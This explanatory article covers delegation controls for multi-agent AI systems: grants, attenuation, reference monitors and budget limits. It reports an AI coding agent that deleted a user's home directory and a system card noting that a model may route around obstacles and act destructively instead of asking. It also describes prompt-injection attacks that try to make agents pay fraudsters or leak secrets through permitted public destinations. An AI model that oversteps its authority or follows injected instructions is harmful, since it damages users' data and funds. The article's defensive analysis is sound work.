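# Bounded delegation and non-delegable authority in multi-agent AI systems

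## How authority passes from a user to an agent and its sub-agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or sending an email, and ordinary software carries them out. Many agents work in groups, where one receives the user's request, splits it up and gives the pieces to others. It can also give them authority to read, spend, send or delete. An agent's authority is what it has permission to do, which can be much less than what it is able to do. Bounded delegation and non-delegable authority are two controls on how agents pass authority on. Under bounded delegation, an agent passes on authority only within explicit limits, such as which files another agent may open and for how long. Non-delegable authority, or reserved authority, is authority that its holder may not pass on at all.

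An incident in July 2026 illustrates the gap between what an agent is permitted to do and what it is able to do. On 10 July, a day after OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models, the AI investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home directory, the folder that holds a user's documents and settings. He had asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, according to *MASDRIFT* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of whether a user's limits survive delegation. Codex was running in its Ultra mode, which Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes as delegating work to submodels. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent with a reviewing role reportedly misread the location of the home directory and ran a command that deletes a folder and everything inside it. Shumer stopped the command partway.

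Thibault Sottiaux, an engineering lead at OpenAI, responded with a public statement, which Simon Willison (2026) reproduced. OpenAI had looked into a handful of reports, and Sottiaux wrote that the deletions most commonly happened when Codex ran in full-access mode with neither its sandbox nor its automatic review switched on. A sandbox is a barrier that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach; Bolin (2026), in *Inside the Codex sandbox*, describes Codex's version as enforcing limits that the user controls. The automatic review looks for high-risk actions and rejects them. The error itself was small. $HOME is a variable, a name that stands for the location of the home directory. The model tried to point the name at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake. (If the new value has not taken hold when a delete command runs, the name still stands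 for the user's own files.)

Sottiaux called this an "honest mistake" and an extremely rare one, but OpenAI had some warning of it. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* notes that OpenAI's own system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, records that GPT-5.6 can look for a way around an obstacle and take destructive action where it should have asked the user. Instructions to be especially persistent make this worse. eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* adds that OpenAI had found the model slightly less reliable than its predecessor at leaving protected data alone. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'* quotes the remedies Sottiaux announced, which were new instructions to the model and safeguards in the software around it.

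Xu and colleagues write that the user's request never authorized access to the whole file system. That is true, but full access is also a setting, and whoever turns it on lets the software reach every file. The agent could therefore delete the home directory, though it had no permission to. It is less clear how much delegation contributed. Shumer reported that a sub-agent ran the command, while Sottiaux, explaining what happened to several users, described a mishandled variable and missing protections. A single agent with the same access could have made the same mistake.

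### Tool calls and hand-offs

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a function and supplies its inputs, such as "delete" and the path of a folder. The software around the model runs the call and returns the result. Nothing happens to the user's files until that software runs the call, so a check there can stop a bad call.

In a group of agents, the lead agent, which developers often call an orchestrator, receives the user's request and divides the work. A sub-agent receives part of the task from another agent in a message called a hand-off. The hand-off is often ordinary prose, and a sub-agent may know nothing about the original request beyond what the lead agent wrote. Agents can also pass work to one another as equals, without a lead agent. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes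 this arrangement from the hierarchical one.

A sub-agent's instructions come from the hand-off, but its ability to act comes from the accounts, passwords and file permissions with which its tool calls run. On an ordinary operating system, a program that starts another program passes on its own user's rights unless someone arranges otherwise. A lead agent can write "tidy the reports folder" to a sub-agent whose commands can reach the entire disk, and that instruction does not narrow the sub-agent's access.

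### A finance assistant

In a hypothetical example, a company runs a finance assistant that checks suppliers' invoices and prepares payments. The user, an employee in the finance department, asks it to check this week's invoices and prepare the payments, but says that no money may leave the company until she has approved the batch. The lead agent splits the job among three sub-agents.

| Party | Work | Authority the work requires |
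|---|---|---|
| User | Requests the check and decides whether to pay | Approve a payment batch |
| Lead agent | Divides the work, collects the results, submits the batch after approval | Start sub-agents; submit a batch that the user has approved |
| Invoice reader | Extracts the supplier, amount and bank details from each invoice | Read the invoice folder |
| Order matcher | Compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record | Read purchase orders and delivery records |
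| Batch drafter | Turns the matched invoices into a draft payment batch | Create and edit a draft batch |

A principal is a person or agent that another agent acts for. The user is the lead agent's principal, and the lead agent is the principal of the three sub-agents.

The example resembles a task in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, where agents have to query a queue of vendor payments, fetch the purchase orders and receiving records, check for anomalies and draft a batch. The user does not authorize them to issue payments or post to the general ledger, the company's main book of accounts, and restricts the payment records to the internal finance team. The agents still have access to the tools for paying and posting, as well as those for reading and drafting. The benchmark contains no attacker or malicious agent. Xu and colleagues wanted to see whether the ordinary tendency to finish a job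 is enough to make agents continue past the point where the user told them to stop.

### What delegation transfers

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind define intelligent delegation as a sequence of decisions about allocating a task that also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. They distinguish it from splitting a job into smaller ones and from routine outsourcing, as when a program calls a subroutine. Their definition also requires clear roles and boundaries, clarity of intent, and a way to establish trust between the parties.

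The order matcher's task is to match, say, forty invoices. Its authority is permission to open the purchase orders and delivery records. Its responsibility is the obligation to match the invoices properly, which includes reporting any that fit no order. Accountability means having to answer for the result afterwards, for example by explaining to an auditor why the company paid a false invoice, and bearing the consequences.

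These four can pass to an agent separately, and much of the trouble with delegation arises when they do. A lead agent can assign the matching without arranging access to the orders. The sub-agent then lacks the authority to do its task, and it may stall or look for another way to get access, a habit that OpenAI's system card records. In Shumer's case, by contrast, the agent had authority over a whole disk for a task about one folder. Unlike a task, authority also stays with the agent that passes it on. When the lead agent lets the order matcher read the purchase orders, the lead agent can still read them, so each hand-off increases the number of agents with that authority.

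Responsibility tends to weaken as a request passes from agent to agent. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organizations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. They argue that safety training and system instructions define this zone for current models, which comply with a request if it breaks no hard rule. Each agent in a chain can then pass on a slightly distorted request without questioning it. A sub-agent may also be unlikely to challenge the agent above it, because models tend to agree and follow instructions. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to recognize when a request seems permissible but is ambiguous in context, and to check with the delegator or a person before acting. This safeguard depends on the sub-agent's judgment, so it is weaker than a limit that holds whatever the sub-agent decides.

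Accountability is the hardest of the four to transfer literally. A sub-agent that exists for ninety seconds cannot repay a supplier or answer questions in an audit. Delegation can add parties who must account for their work (the order matcher to the lead agent, the lead agent to the user), but it probably cannot release the people and the company at the top from their own accountability. They need a record of who granted what to whom so that they can answer for work they did not see.

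### Two different limits

A user could in principle keep control by checking every action herself, but Tomašev and colleagues point out that one person can supervise only so many workers before fatigue and errors set in. Managers call this limit the span of control, and nobody has settled what it is for AI agents. Deciding in advance what the agents may do leaves her less to check.

Bounded delegation limits how much authority passes from a user to an agent and from that agent to its sub-agents. For example, a sub-agent that reads invoices may be allowed to open this week's invoice folder for one hour, without passing that access to another agent. Non-delegable authority is the part of the lead agent's authority that it may use but not pass on. The lead agent can delegate only from the rest of its authority, and bounded delegation limits how much of that a sub-agent receives.

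Bounded delegation and non-delegable authority cannot substitute for each other. A company could use bounded delegation to let the batch drafter pay invoices of up to €500 each, but even with that tight limit, a sub-agent would be moving money. If the company makes payment non-delegable, the batch drafter cannot pay any amount. However, if the invoice reader can also open the payroll folder, only a limit on its reading access would prevent that.

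Reserved authority also differs from forbidden authority, because its holder can still use it. The finance example has two reserved actions, each with a different holder. Only the user may approve a batch, and she may not tell the lead agent to approve whatever looks right. Once she has approved a batch, the lead agent may submit it to the bank but may not delegate that step to a sub-agent. Whether an action should be reserved depends in large part on how hard it is to undo.

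The pairing of bounded delegation with non-delegable authority comes from governance writing. In a preprint posted on Zenodo in February 2026, Anthony MacFarland lists both among the controls for systems that create their own sub-agents, along with checking that an action is admissible before it runs, revocation over the life of a grant, and evidence good enough for an audit. MacFarland treats the risks of such systems as problems of delegation and accountability, without assuming emergent intelligence, and maps the controls to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organization. The preprint proposes what companies should put in place but does not provide evidence that the controls work.

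Xu and colleagues reach a similar position from the technical side. Under their principle, delegation may copy or narrow the authority that the user granted, but it may not create authority, widen it or activate it early. The ban on early activation matters most for the finance assistant, because a batch that is ready for payment is easily mistaken for one the user has authorized. Xu and colleagues state expressly that neither finished preparation nor agreement among the agents counts as the user's authorization. The assistant therefore still needs that authorization when the batch drafter has finished, every invoice matches and the three sub-agents agree that the batch is correct.

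### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the standard statement of least privilege, which is that every program and every user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires. The main reason for the principle was to limit the damage from accidents and errors like the one in the Codex case. Even with the same mistake about $HOME, the operating system would have blocked the deletion if the sub-agent's commands had been able to reach only the project directory.

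The principle depends on someone knowing in advance what the job requires, which is reasonable to expect for a fixed program. But a lead agent decides how to divide the work as the job proceeds, and the order matcher may find halfway through that an invoice refers to a contract in the legal department's files. The invoice then stays unmatched unless someone widens the matcher's access.

Least privilege also doesn't prevent another party from getting a program to misuse power that it needs for legitimate work. Norm Hardy named this problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He described a compiler on a commercial computer that many customers shared. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. Customers could name a file to receive its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file, which was in the same directory. The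 compiler overwrote the billing records. The write succeeded because the compiler had permission to change that file, even though the customer did not, and the compiler had no way to determine whether it was using the customer's authority or its own.

Shumer's loss was not a case of this kind, since nobody else's purpose was involved, but one could easily arise with the finance assistant. A supplier might put a line in an invoice telling whatever software reads it to replace the bank details on file and pay at once, a technique known as prompt injection. The invoice reader cannot carry out the instruction because it can only read, but it can copy the line into its report to the lead agent, which can submit payments. The deputy in this case is the lead agent, and the request reaches it from a sub-agent. Taking payment authority away from the sub-agents achieves little if a message from one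 of them is enough to make the lead agent pay. The software that submits the batch has to check for the user's approval and get it from the user, not from a sub-agent's report that she gave it.

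## Writing a grant that sub-agents can only narrow

A program can check an agent's authority only if someone has recorded that authority in a form the program can read. This record, called a grant, lists what one party permits another to do and the limits on that permission. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) specifies a grant in detail and tests a program that enforces it. The program, also called DelegateGuard, is a reference monitor, which runs outside the model and checks every action that moves data before the action takes place.

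Tran-Truong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a confidential contract. A user asks for a summary, and the lead agent passes the formatting to a sub-agent. The contract contains a prompt injection instructing the agents to send the restrictive covenants to an outside web address. A sub-agent that can reach that address could send them. It could also create its own sub-agent with wider access, or keep using its access after the user has cancelled the task. Tran-Truong and colleagues trace these failures to subtasks that inherit more authority than they need and keep it too long. Their remedy is attenuation, the rule that a passed-on grant may be no wider than the one it came from. Several recent proposals share this rule, though *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes the agreement as a design intuition among a few early sources rather than a settled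 consensus.

### The parts of a grant and the two tests

Tran-Truong and colleagues write a grant as a tuple, an ordered list of parts:

G = ⟨h, p, L, O, S, d, r⟩

The holder h is the agent that may use the grant, and p is the purpose for which it may do so. L is a set of labels on data, such as "confidential contract clause". Connectors, the software that fetches data from a mailbox or a database, attach these labels. O is a set of operations, such as reading, transforming or transmitting. S is the set of destinations where data may go, such as a reply to the user, an internal note or a web address. The remaining delegation depth, d, is how many more times agents can pass the authority on, and r shows whether someone has revoked the grant. Grants in the prototype have no expiry time, although a company could add one.

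The monitor applies one test when an agent proposes an action and another when an agent asks to create a child grant, which is a grant for a sub-agent. In the table, ∈ means "is a member of" and ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to".

| Part of the grant | An action passes if | A child grant passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | the agent proposing it is the holder | no condition |
| Purpose | its purpose equals the grant's or falls under it | its purpose equals the parent's or falls under it |
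| Labels | the labels of the data it moves ⊆ L | L(child) ⊆ L(parent) |
| Operations | its operation ∈ O | O(child) ⊆ O(parent) |
| Destinations | its destination ∈ S | S(child) ⊆ S(parent) |
| Depth | no condition | d(child) < d(parent) |
| Revocation | every grant in the chain is active | the parent grant is active |

The monitor refuses any action or child grant that fails even one condition in its column. The check takes one or two microseconds and gives the same result each time, whatever the model has read.

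The child-grant test does not compare holders, because delegation is meant to give authority to another agent. Depth is the only part that must shrink. A holder whose grant has depth zero cannot delegate, so every chain of grants ends.

If each child grant's destinations lie within its parent's, they also lie within those of the root grant, the first in the chain. A sub-agent five levels down therefore cannot hold anything missing from the root grant. Tran-Truong and colleagues state this as a safety property. Every transmission that runs has an unbroken chain of active grants leading back to the user, in which each grant attenuates the one before and the last one permits the transmission.

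The property covers only actions that pass through the monitor. A sub-agent that can open its own network connection can send data unchecked, so Tran-Truong and colleagues want a company to restrict the agents' network access as well.

### Grants for the finance assistant

The table shows a grant for the finance assistant's lead agent, a child grant for the invoice reader that passes the test, and another that fails.

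| Part | Lead agent | Invoice reader, accepted | Invoice reader, refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | payables/weekly-check | payables/weekly-check/extract | payables/weekly-check/extract |
| Labels | invoice, purchase order, delivery record | invoice | invoice |
| Operations | read, transform, transmit, delegate | read, transform, transmit | read, transform, transmit |
| Destinations | reply to user, internal workspace, draft batch | internal workspace | internal workspace, supplier email |
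| Depth | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Status | active | active | active |

The accepted grant adds a slash and further text to the lead agent's purpose, which is how DelegateGuard marks a narrower purpose. The accepted grant's labels, operations and destinations all appear in the lead agent's grant, and its depth is lower. The invoice reader can open invoices, extract the details and put them in the internal workspace, where the lead agent collects them.

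The refused grant differs in one entry. Suppose some of the invoices are illegible, and the lead agent decides that the reader should email the suppliers for better copies. The idea is sensible, but the monitor refuses the grant before the reader starts work because supplier email is not among the lead agent's own destinations. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, calls for a new grant from an independent authority in such cases. Here that authority would be the user or someone else at the company who is allowed to decide whether the assistant can email suppliers.

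The action test then applies to each action the reader takes under the accepted grant. If the reader tries to follow an instruction in an invoice to forward the invoice to an outside address, the action fails because the destination isn't allowed. If it tries to copy a purchase order into the workspace, the action fails because the label isn't allowed, even though the destination is.

Attenuation does not stop the lead agent from granting more authority than a sub-agent needs. The lead agent could give the invoice reader every label, operation and destination it holds, and the child grant would pass as long as the depth fell from one to zero. Attenuation alone therefore cannot reserve an action for the lead agent.

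Developers can also train the lead agent to request less access for its sub-agents. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) compares a trained model with its untrained version on a boundary dispute task that the lead agent split among an image analyst, a survey analyst and a legal analyst. The trained model gave each sub-agent a narrower set of tools and files, and the team still finished the task. This is a single case, which the researchers chose as representative.

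Designers also differ on what should happen when an agent asks for too much. In *L3M* (2026), a system in which agents create child agents, the request is refused rather than trimmed to fit. *Bounded Agents* (2026) instead limits the child to what two scopes have in common, while forbidden combinations of actions accumulate. Under this rule, the invoice reader would start work with the internal workspace as its only destination, and the lead agent might not learn until later that no supplier had received an email. Both rules prevent widening, but refusal is probably better for work like the finance assistant's because it shows immediately that the plan and the authority do not match.

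### Six kinds of delegation

DelegateGuard's grant has a fixed set of parts. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) start instead from the terms on which one party may act for another. They borrow the structure of delegation in contract law, where a delegator assigns a duty, a delegate performs it, and an obligee is entitled to the performance, but in their system software re-evaluates the terms at each request. They distinguish six kinds of delegation, shown here with examples from the finance assistant.

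| Kind | Meaning | Example | Part of DelegateGuard's grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | The delegate acts for the delegator without constraints | The assistant can do anything the employee can do | None |
| Scoped | The delegate gets a subset of the delegator's actions or resources | The reader may open only invoices | Labels, operations, destinations |
| Conditional | The authority holds only while a condition is true | The matcher may open orders only from the company network | None |
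| Depth-bounded | Agents may pass the authority on at most K times | The reader may not pass its access on (K = 0) | Depth |
| Temporal | The authority holds only for a certain period | The reader's access ends after an hour | None in the prototype |
| Group | Several principals must authorize the delegation | Two of three finance managers must agree | None |

A grant can combine these kinds, for example by being both scoped and conditional. Ibrahim and Li treat temporal delegation as a special case of conditional delegation. Full delegation amounts to impersonation, since the agent can do whatever the person can. The full-access setting in the Codex case came close to full delegation.

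Ibrahim and Li then build a model in which an agent may open a document only if a chain of valid delegations connects the agent to a person who may open it, and the agent is working in a session whose scope covers the document. They prove that every access an agent obtains meets these requirements, provided the permission system satisfies certain conditions. Depth-bounded and group delegation fit the model less well. Limiting delegation to K levels requires a separate relation for each level, and approval by several people requires an outside check before the delegation enters the system.

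### Deciding which of two scopes is narrower

Every child-grant test must determine whether one scope lies within another. Ibrahim and Li note that attenuation therefore requires a semantic ordering of scopes (a rule for comparing them by what they cover), and that the right ordering depends on the domain. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* gives the example of "read customer case 123", which is narrower than "read all support records". A program can't determine this from the wording alone and also needs the information that case 123 is a support record.

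Two scopes can overlap without either containing the other, such as permission to read one supplier's invoices from every year and permission to read every supplier's invoices from this week. An agent that holds one of these permissions cannot pass on the other, even if it looks narrower.

File paths are easy to compare because folders already form a tree. Access to /finance/invoices/july is narrower than access to /finance/invoices because the first folder is inside the second. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) gives a precise rule for this comparison. It is an individual draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and its author works at the vendor Tenuo. The rule first resolves any "..", which means "go up one level", and then compares the paths folder by folder. Without the first step, /finance/invoices/../payroll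 would appear to be inside the invoice folder, although it leads to /finance/payroll.

Numbers and lists are almost as simple. Permission to draft payments of up to €300 is narrower than permission for up to €500, and a list of two suppliers is narrower than a list of five that includes them. But if a parent grant names five approved suppliers, Niyikiza's rules reject a child grant for "every supplier except Acme" because it would admit suppliers outside the five.

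Niyikiza requires any new comparison rule to have three properties. It must be decidable, so that the program always reaches an answer in finite time. It must be deterministic, so that two independent programs reach the same answer. It must also be sound, meaning that if the rule accepts a child's limit, every value that satisfies that limit also satisfies the parent's. A sound rule may still refuse some grants that are narrower if it cannot verify them. Such refusals leave some of the user's work undone but do not widen anyone's authority.

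A purpose written in ordinary language does not meet these requirements. Two finance managers could reasonably disagree about whether "check this week's invoices" includes asking suppliers to resend illegible ones. A language model can assess this, but its answer may change with the wording, and nobody can prove that it never accepts a purpose that is too broad.

DelegateGuard avoids the question by having people arrange purposes in a hierarchy beforehand. The purpose "payables/weekly-check/extract" falls under "payables/weekly-check" only because someone named it that way. The monitor compares the characters and cannot check whether the agent is actually extracting invoice details. In Tran-Truong and colleagues' tests, attacks that manipulated the purpose gained nothing because the limits on labels and destinations still applied. This suggests that those limits provide most of the protection,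 while the purpose is mainly useful to someone who reads the records later.

This difficulty is older than AI agents. OAuth is a widely used standard that lets one application access another on a user's behalf. Slides from an IETF (2021) session list several ways OAuth could handle comparing two detailed permission requests, including giving no guidance. The editors proposed giving some examples and leaving the comparison rule to whoever defines each type of permission.

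More recent systems often fall back on a model. When fixed rules cannot compare a tool call with the authorized scope, Xu and colleagues use a separate scope-checking model. If that model fails to answer, they treat the result as uncertain, which does not count as permission. This safeguard does not protect against a confident wrong answer.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) instead proposes translating ordinary-language instructions into structured permissions that people can read and audit. It distinguishes task scoping, which limits the actions and workflows an agent may perform, from resource scoping. Ibrahim and Li consider limits on resources more tractable than limits on actions. For the finance assistant, "may open these folders" is easier to enforce than "may do what checking invoices requires".

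### DelegateGuard in experiments

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office workflows: sorting email, scheduling meetings, summarizing a contract, reviewing code and following up with customers. Each workflow had one legitimate destination for its data. In each attack, the attacker instructed the agent to commit one of three violations: sending data outside, creating a child grant with wider authority, or acting after revocation. The instructions arrived through one of three channels: a tool's output, shared memory or a message from another agent. Combining the workflows, violations and channels gave 45 attacked workflows. Each had a benign control in which the agent made the transmission the task required, so a monitor that blocked everything would have failed all the controls.

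With scripted proposals, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 controls. As Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that the program follows its specification, because each attack was a request for something outside the grant. The same applies to a larger run over 517,401 emails from the public Enron corpus, in which the monitor never read the text of the messages.

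The researchers then put two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the position of a sub-agent that had read the attacker's instructions. Qwen proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the 45 traces and Llama in 44. The monitor blocked every one. Llama completed all five benign tasks, while Qwen completed four and missed the fifth because it abstained, not because the monitor refused. The result supports a check outside the model, but it is weak evidence of how often the strongest current models would follow such instructions, and Tran-Truong and colleagues leave frontier models to future work.

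A further study of 90 runs let Qwen agents exchange free-form messages. When the monitor blocked an action, the agents were notified and had one chance to change the plan. The model proposed 102 unsafe actions in total. Without restrictions, data leaked in 38 of the 45 attacked runs (84%). With DelegateGuard, it leaked in nine (20%), and the agents completed all 45 benign tasks. In one email workflow, the model used its second chance to propose the same forbidden transmission, and the monitor blocked it again.

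The figure of 0.20 depends on the benchmark's mix of workflows. All nine leaks occurred in code review, the only one of the five workflows whose legitimate destination, a comment on a code repository, was visible to outsiders. A benchmark with more public destinations would have produced a higher rate. Tran-Truong and colleagues ran related attacks on three more workflows with public destinations, and 36 of 84 succeeded. None succeeded when they treated every legitimate destination as internal.

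They also compared DelegateGuard with simpler controls on 26 attacks. Some attacks involved requests for authority outside the grant, as before. Others stayed within the grant, for example by dropping the label from secret data, passing a secret to another sub-agent through shared memory, or hiding a secret in a permitted public comment.

| Control | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, out of 5 |
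|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 18 | 0 |
| Fixed list of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on where labelled data may go | 3 | 0 |
| Filter that blocks any output containing the secret | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

On this measure, a fixed list of destinations did as well as DelegateGuard. It did nearly as well on a larger set of 93 attacks, allowing 12 leaks to DelegateGuard's nine. In scripted runs of whole workflows, the leak rate was 0.73 without restrictions and 0.20 under either control. Most of the reduction in leaks therefore comes from limiting destinations, which does not require an elaborate grant.

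The evidence for the elaborate grant comes from ten other tests. In five, a sub-agent made an otherwise legitimate transmission after someone had cancelled the task. In the other five, it sent the wrong data to a permitted destination. The list allowed all ten transmissions, and DelegateGuard blocked them all. The sample is small, and the researchers designed the cases around features that a list lacks. Still, a company would want to prevent both failures. An invoice reader that keeps working after the user cancels the payment run is a realistic problem.

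### Leaks through a permitted destination

Better programming could not fix the leaks in code review, as Tran-Truong and colleagues prove in their Proposition 1. It covers any monitor that bases its decisions on the holder, purpose, labels, operations, destinations and chain of grants, but not on a message's content or the amount of data in it. If some chain of grants permits a destination and outsiders can see what arrives there, then there is an execution in which the monitor lets arbitrary secret content leave through that destination.

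The proof starts with a harmless message that the monitor permits. We replace its content with a secret and leave everything else unchanged, including the sender, stated purpose, labels and destination. The monitor's decision depends only on what stayed the same, so it permits the new message too, and an outsider can read the secret.

More accurate labels do not remove the problem. In the code-review workflow, the agent needs information about an unpublished vulnerability to write its comment, so the grant has to permit data with that label in the comment. The monitor then cannot distinguish a comment that asks for a fix from one that describes how to exploit the flaw. The labels were also less reliable in this test than in the design, where connectors attach them. In the test, the monitor accepted whatever labels the agent declared, so a compromised agent could leave them out.

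The finance assistant would have the same problem if the company let it email suppliers about their payments. Suppliers are outsiders, and email to them would be permitted, so a compromised agent could send one supplier's prices to another. Narrowing the sub-agents' grants further would not help as long as one of them could still email suppliers.

The proposition follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it shows a company where to stop refining its grants. The company then has to remove the public destination or add a check that depends on content. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining the grant with declassification, an explicit decision by a trusted party that certain information may leave, and with monitoring of content sent to visible destinations. Monitoring all output would block too much legitimate work. In the scripted runs, the output filter stopped every leak,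 but the agents completed only 20% of the benign tasks because legitimate messages often contained the protected data.

Tran-Truong and colleagues have not yet tested the combination. The finance assistant could use a simpler version, in which ordinary software writes the emails to suppliers from a template. The agent would supply only an invoice number, an amount and a date, which would leave little room for anything else.

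### Mistakes in the root grant

Every guarantee so far assumes that the root grant is correct. In DelegateGuard, a trusted program called the adapter turns the user's task into the root grant. The prototype uses templates for this. To test what happens when the adapter makes a mistake, Tran-Truong and colleagues kept the monitor the same, varied the root grant and the labels in eleven ways, and repeated the 45 attacks and their controls.

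No attack succeeded when the grant was correct. When the adapter added a single outside destination for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The monitor still stopped the other 15, which were attempts to act after revocation, because they did not depend on the destination. No attack succeeded when only the labels were missing, but 30 succeeded when the labels were missing and the extra destination was present.

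Other mistakes made the assistant useless without making it unsafe. The monitor blocked all 45 legitimate actions when the grant left out the transmit operation or when a wrong label fell outside the grant. Extra labels, an unused operation and additional depth made no difference. This is only weak evidence that they are harmless, because the attacks were not designed to exploit them.

Unexpectedly, a purpose that was too broad also blocked all 45 legitimate actions instead of permitting more. Tran-Truong and colleagues do not explain why. Their example purposes separate the top levels with a dot, as in "contract.summarize", but the test recognizes only a slash, so the program may not have treated the broader purpose as containing the narrower one. If so, the ordering of purposes failed even for short strings that people had written specifically for this use.

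For the finance assistant, the most dangerous mistake would be adding supplier email to the root grant because it might be useful someday, and an administrator could easily make it. The child grant that the monitor refused earlier would then pass, and the invoice reader could send invoices outside the company even though attenuation worked as specified. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend that no new outside destination enter a grant unless the user confirms it or a company rule allows it.

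Choosing the root grant is also the step that depends most on interpreting the user's words. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) observes that a model may select the scope, while the cryptography that enforces attenuation only prevents later expansion. *CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) makes the same point with the request "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?". To answer it, an agent has to read both project and personnel records, but the request mentions neither.

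Veski and colleagues therefore train an encoder, a small model that converts text into lists of numbers so that related texts lie close together. The encoder compares the request with every available permission and puts the closest ones, up to a fixed number, in the root grant. On systems with more than 3,100 functions, it retrieved the right bundle of permissions for about 90% of requests and removed 99.5% of the unnecessary permissions that agents would have if given all of the user's permissions. In the remaining cases, attenuation cannot repair the error. A missing permission stalls the task, and any sub-agent may inherit an unnecessary one.

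*Beyond OAuth* (2026) questions whether permissions should be written as a fixed list at all. In its example, a user asks an agent to "transfer a quarter of my Citi balance to Chase". The permitted amount depends on a balance the agent has yet to look up, so a list written in advance has to allow other amounts too. The paper proposes using the user's request itself as the authorization, which would permit only actions that faithfully carry out the request and leave no permission in place afterwards.

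That works best for a request as exact as this one. "Check this week's invoices and prepare the payments" leaves much more open, including which records count as relevant. The company can settle such questions once by writing a template for the weekly invoice run and having someone in finance review it. An unusual request has no template, so a person or a model has to decide what it needs before the first sub-agent starts.

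## Limits on depth, totals and combinations of actions

A group of agents can do more than the user authorized, even with a correct root grant and attenuation at every step. Attenuation compares each grant with the one above it, but does not track the agents' combined spending or past actions.

Suppose the finance assistant may spend €1,000 on paid supplier checks, such as extracts from a company register. This budget is separate from invoice payments, which the lead agent may not delegate. The lead agent gives each of its three sub-agents the full €1,000 limit, and each of these creates three sub-agents with the same limit. Every grant passes the attenuation test, because a child's limit may equal its parent's.

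| Level | Agents | Limit for each | Possible spending at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead agent | 1 | €1,000 | €1,000 |
| Its sub-agents | 3 | €1,000 | €3,000 |
| Their sub-agents | 9 | €1,000 | €9,000 |

Suppose a lead agent with a €1,000 spending limit creates three sub-agents, each of these creates three more, and every agent receives the same limit. The nine agents at the lowest level could together spend €9,000, and all thirteen agents could spend €13,000. In general, if each agent creates b sub-agents with the full limit L, the agents n levels below the lead agent can together spend bⁿ × L. Lowering the limit at each level doesn't necessarily keep total spending within the lead agent's limit. If the three sub-agents have limits of €900 and the nine agents below them have limits of €800, those nine could still spend €7,200.

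Nine agents with access to the invoice folder can read only the files that one agent could, so permission to read does not multiply in this way. A budget is different because agents use it up. Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two sub-agents can hold the same narrow permission to spend when there is only enough money left for one of them.

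Some designs leave it to other software to limit totals. Tran-Truong and colleagues specify a child-grant test with no condition on totals. *AIP* (2026), a protocol in which signed tokens carry an agent's authority, records a budget in each token. But that budget is a ceiling for that token only, and the program that verifies the token does not track what its holder has spent.

Agents overspend in practice. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) documents 63 confirmed incidents from the public issue trackers of 21 projects, the most expensive of which cost about $2,150. Most had causes other than delegation, such as an agent repeatedly retrying a failing call. The full catalogue has 110 entries, including feature requests and known gaps, and 11 of them concern delegation to several agents. Khan searched for projects with such problems, so the numbers do not show how common the problems are.

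### Dividing the budget or sharing a counter

One remedy is to divide the budget. An agent's own spending plus the budgets it gives its sub-agents may not exceed its own budget:

own spending + sum of sub-agents' budgets ≤ own budget

The lead agent could keep €100 and give €300 to each of its three sub-agents, and each of those could pass €100 to each of its own three. The thirteen agents could then spend at most €1,000 between them.

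*Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this rule keeps a whole tree of agents within the root budget. The proof works up from agents without sub-agents, which spend no more than their own budgets. A parent's own spending plus its sub-agents' budgets must fit within the parent's budget, so if each sub-agent's branch stays within its budget, the parent's branch does too. The same reasoning applies at every level up to the lead agent. If the plan already lists the agents and their budgets, a program can check the rule before the first model call.

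Someone still has to decide how to divide the resources among sub-agents. *Agent Contracts* (2026), a framework for giving agents explicit resource limits, describes equal shares, shares proportional to each subtask's difficulty, and shares that sub-agents request and a coordinator caps. It also suggests holding back 10–15% for unexpected resource use.

Dividing the budget suits sub-agents that run at the same time, because each can spend its share without knowing what the others spend. But if a lead agent allocates two shares of €600 at the same moment, each may appear to fit within a €1,000 budget even though together they exceed it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires atomic accounting, in which the program checks the remaining budget and deducts the new share in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

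The drawback is that one agent can hold money that another needs. The invoice reader might use €20 of its €300 while the order matcher runs out before checking several suppliers. A shared counter avoids this by letting all the agents draw on the same €1,000 and blocking any purchase that would exceed what remains.

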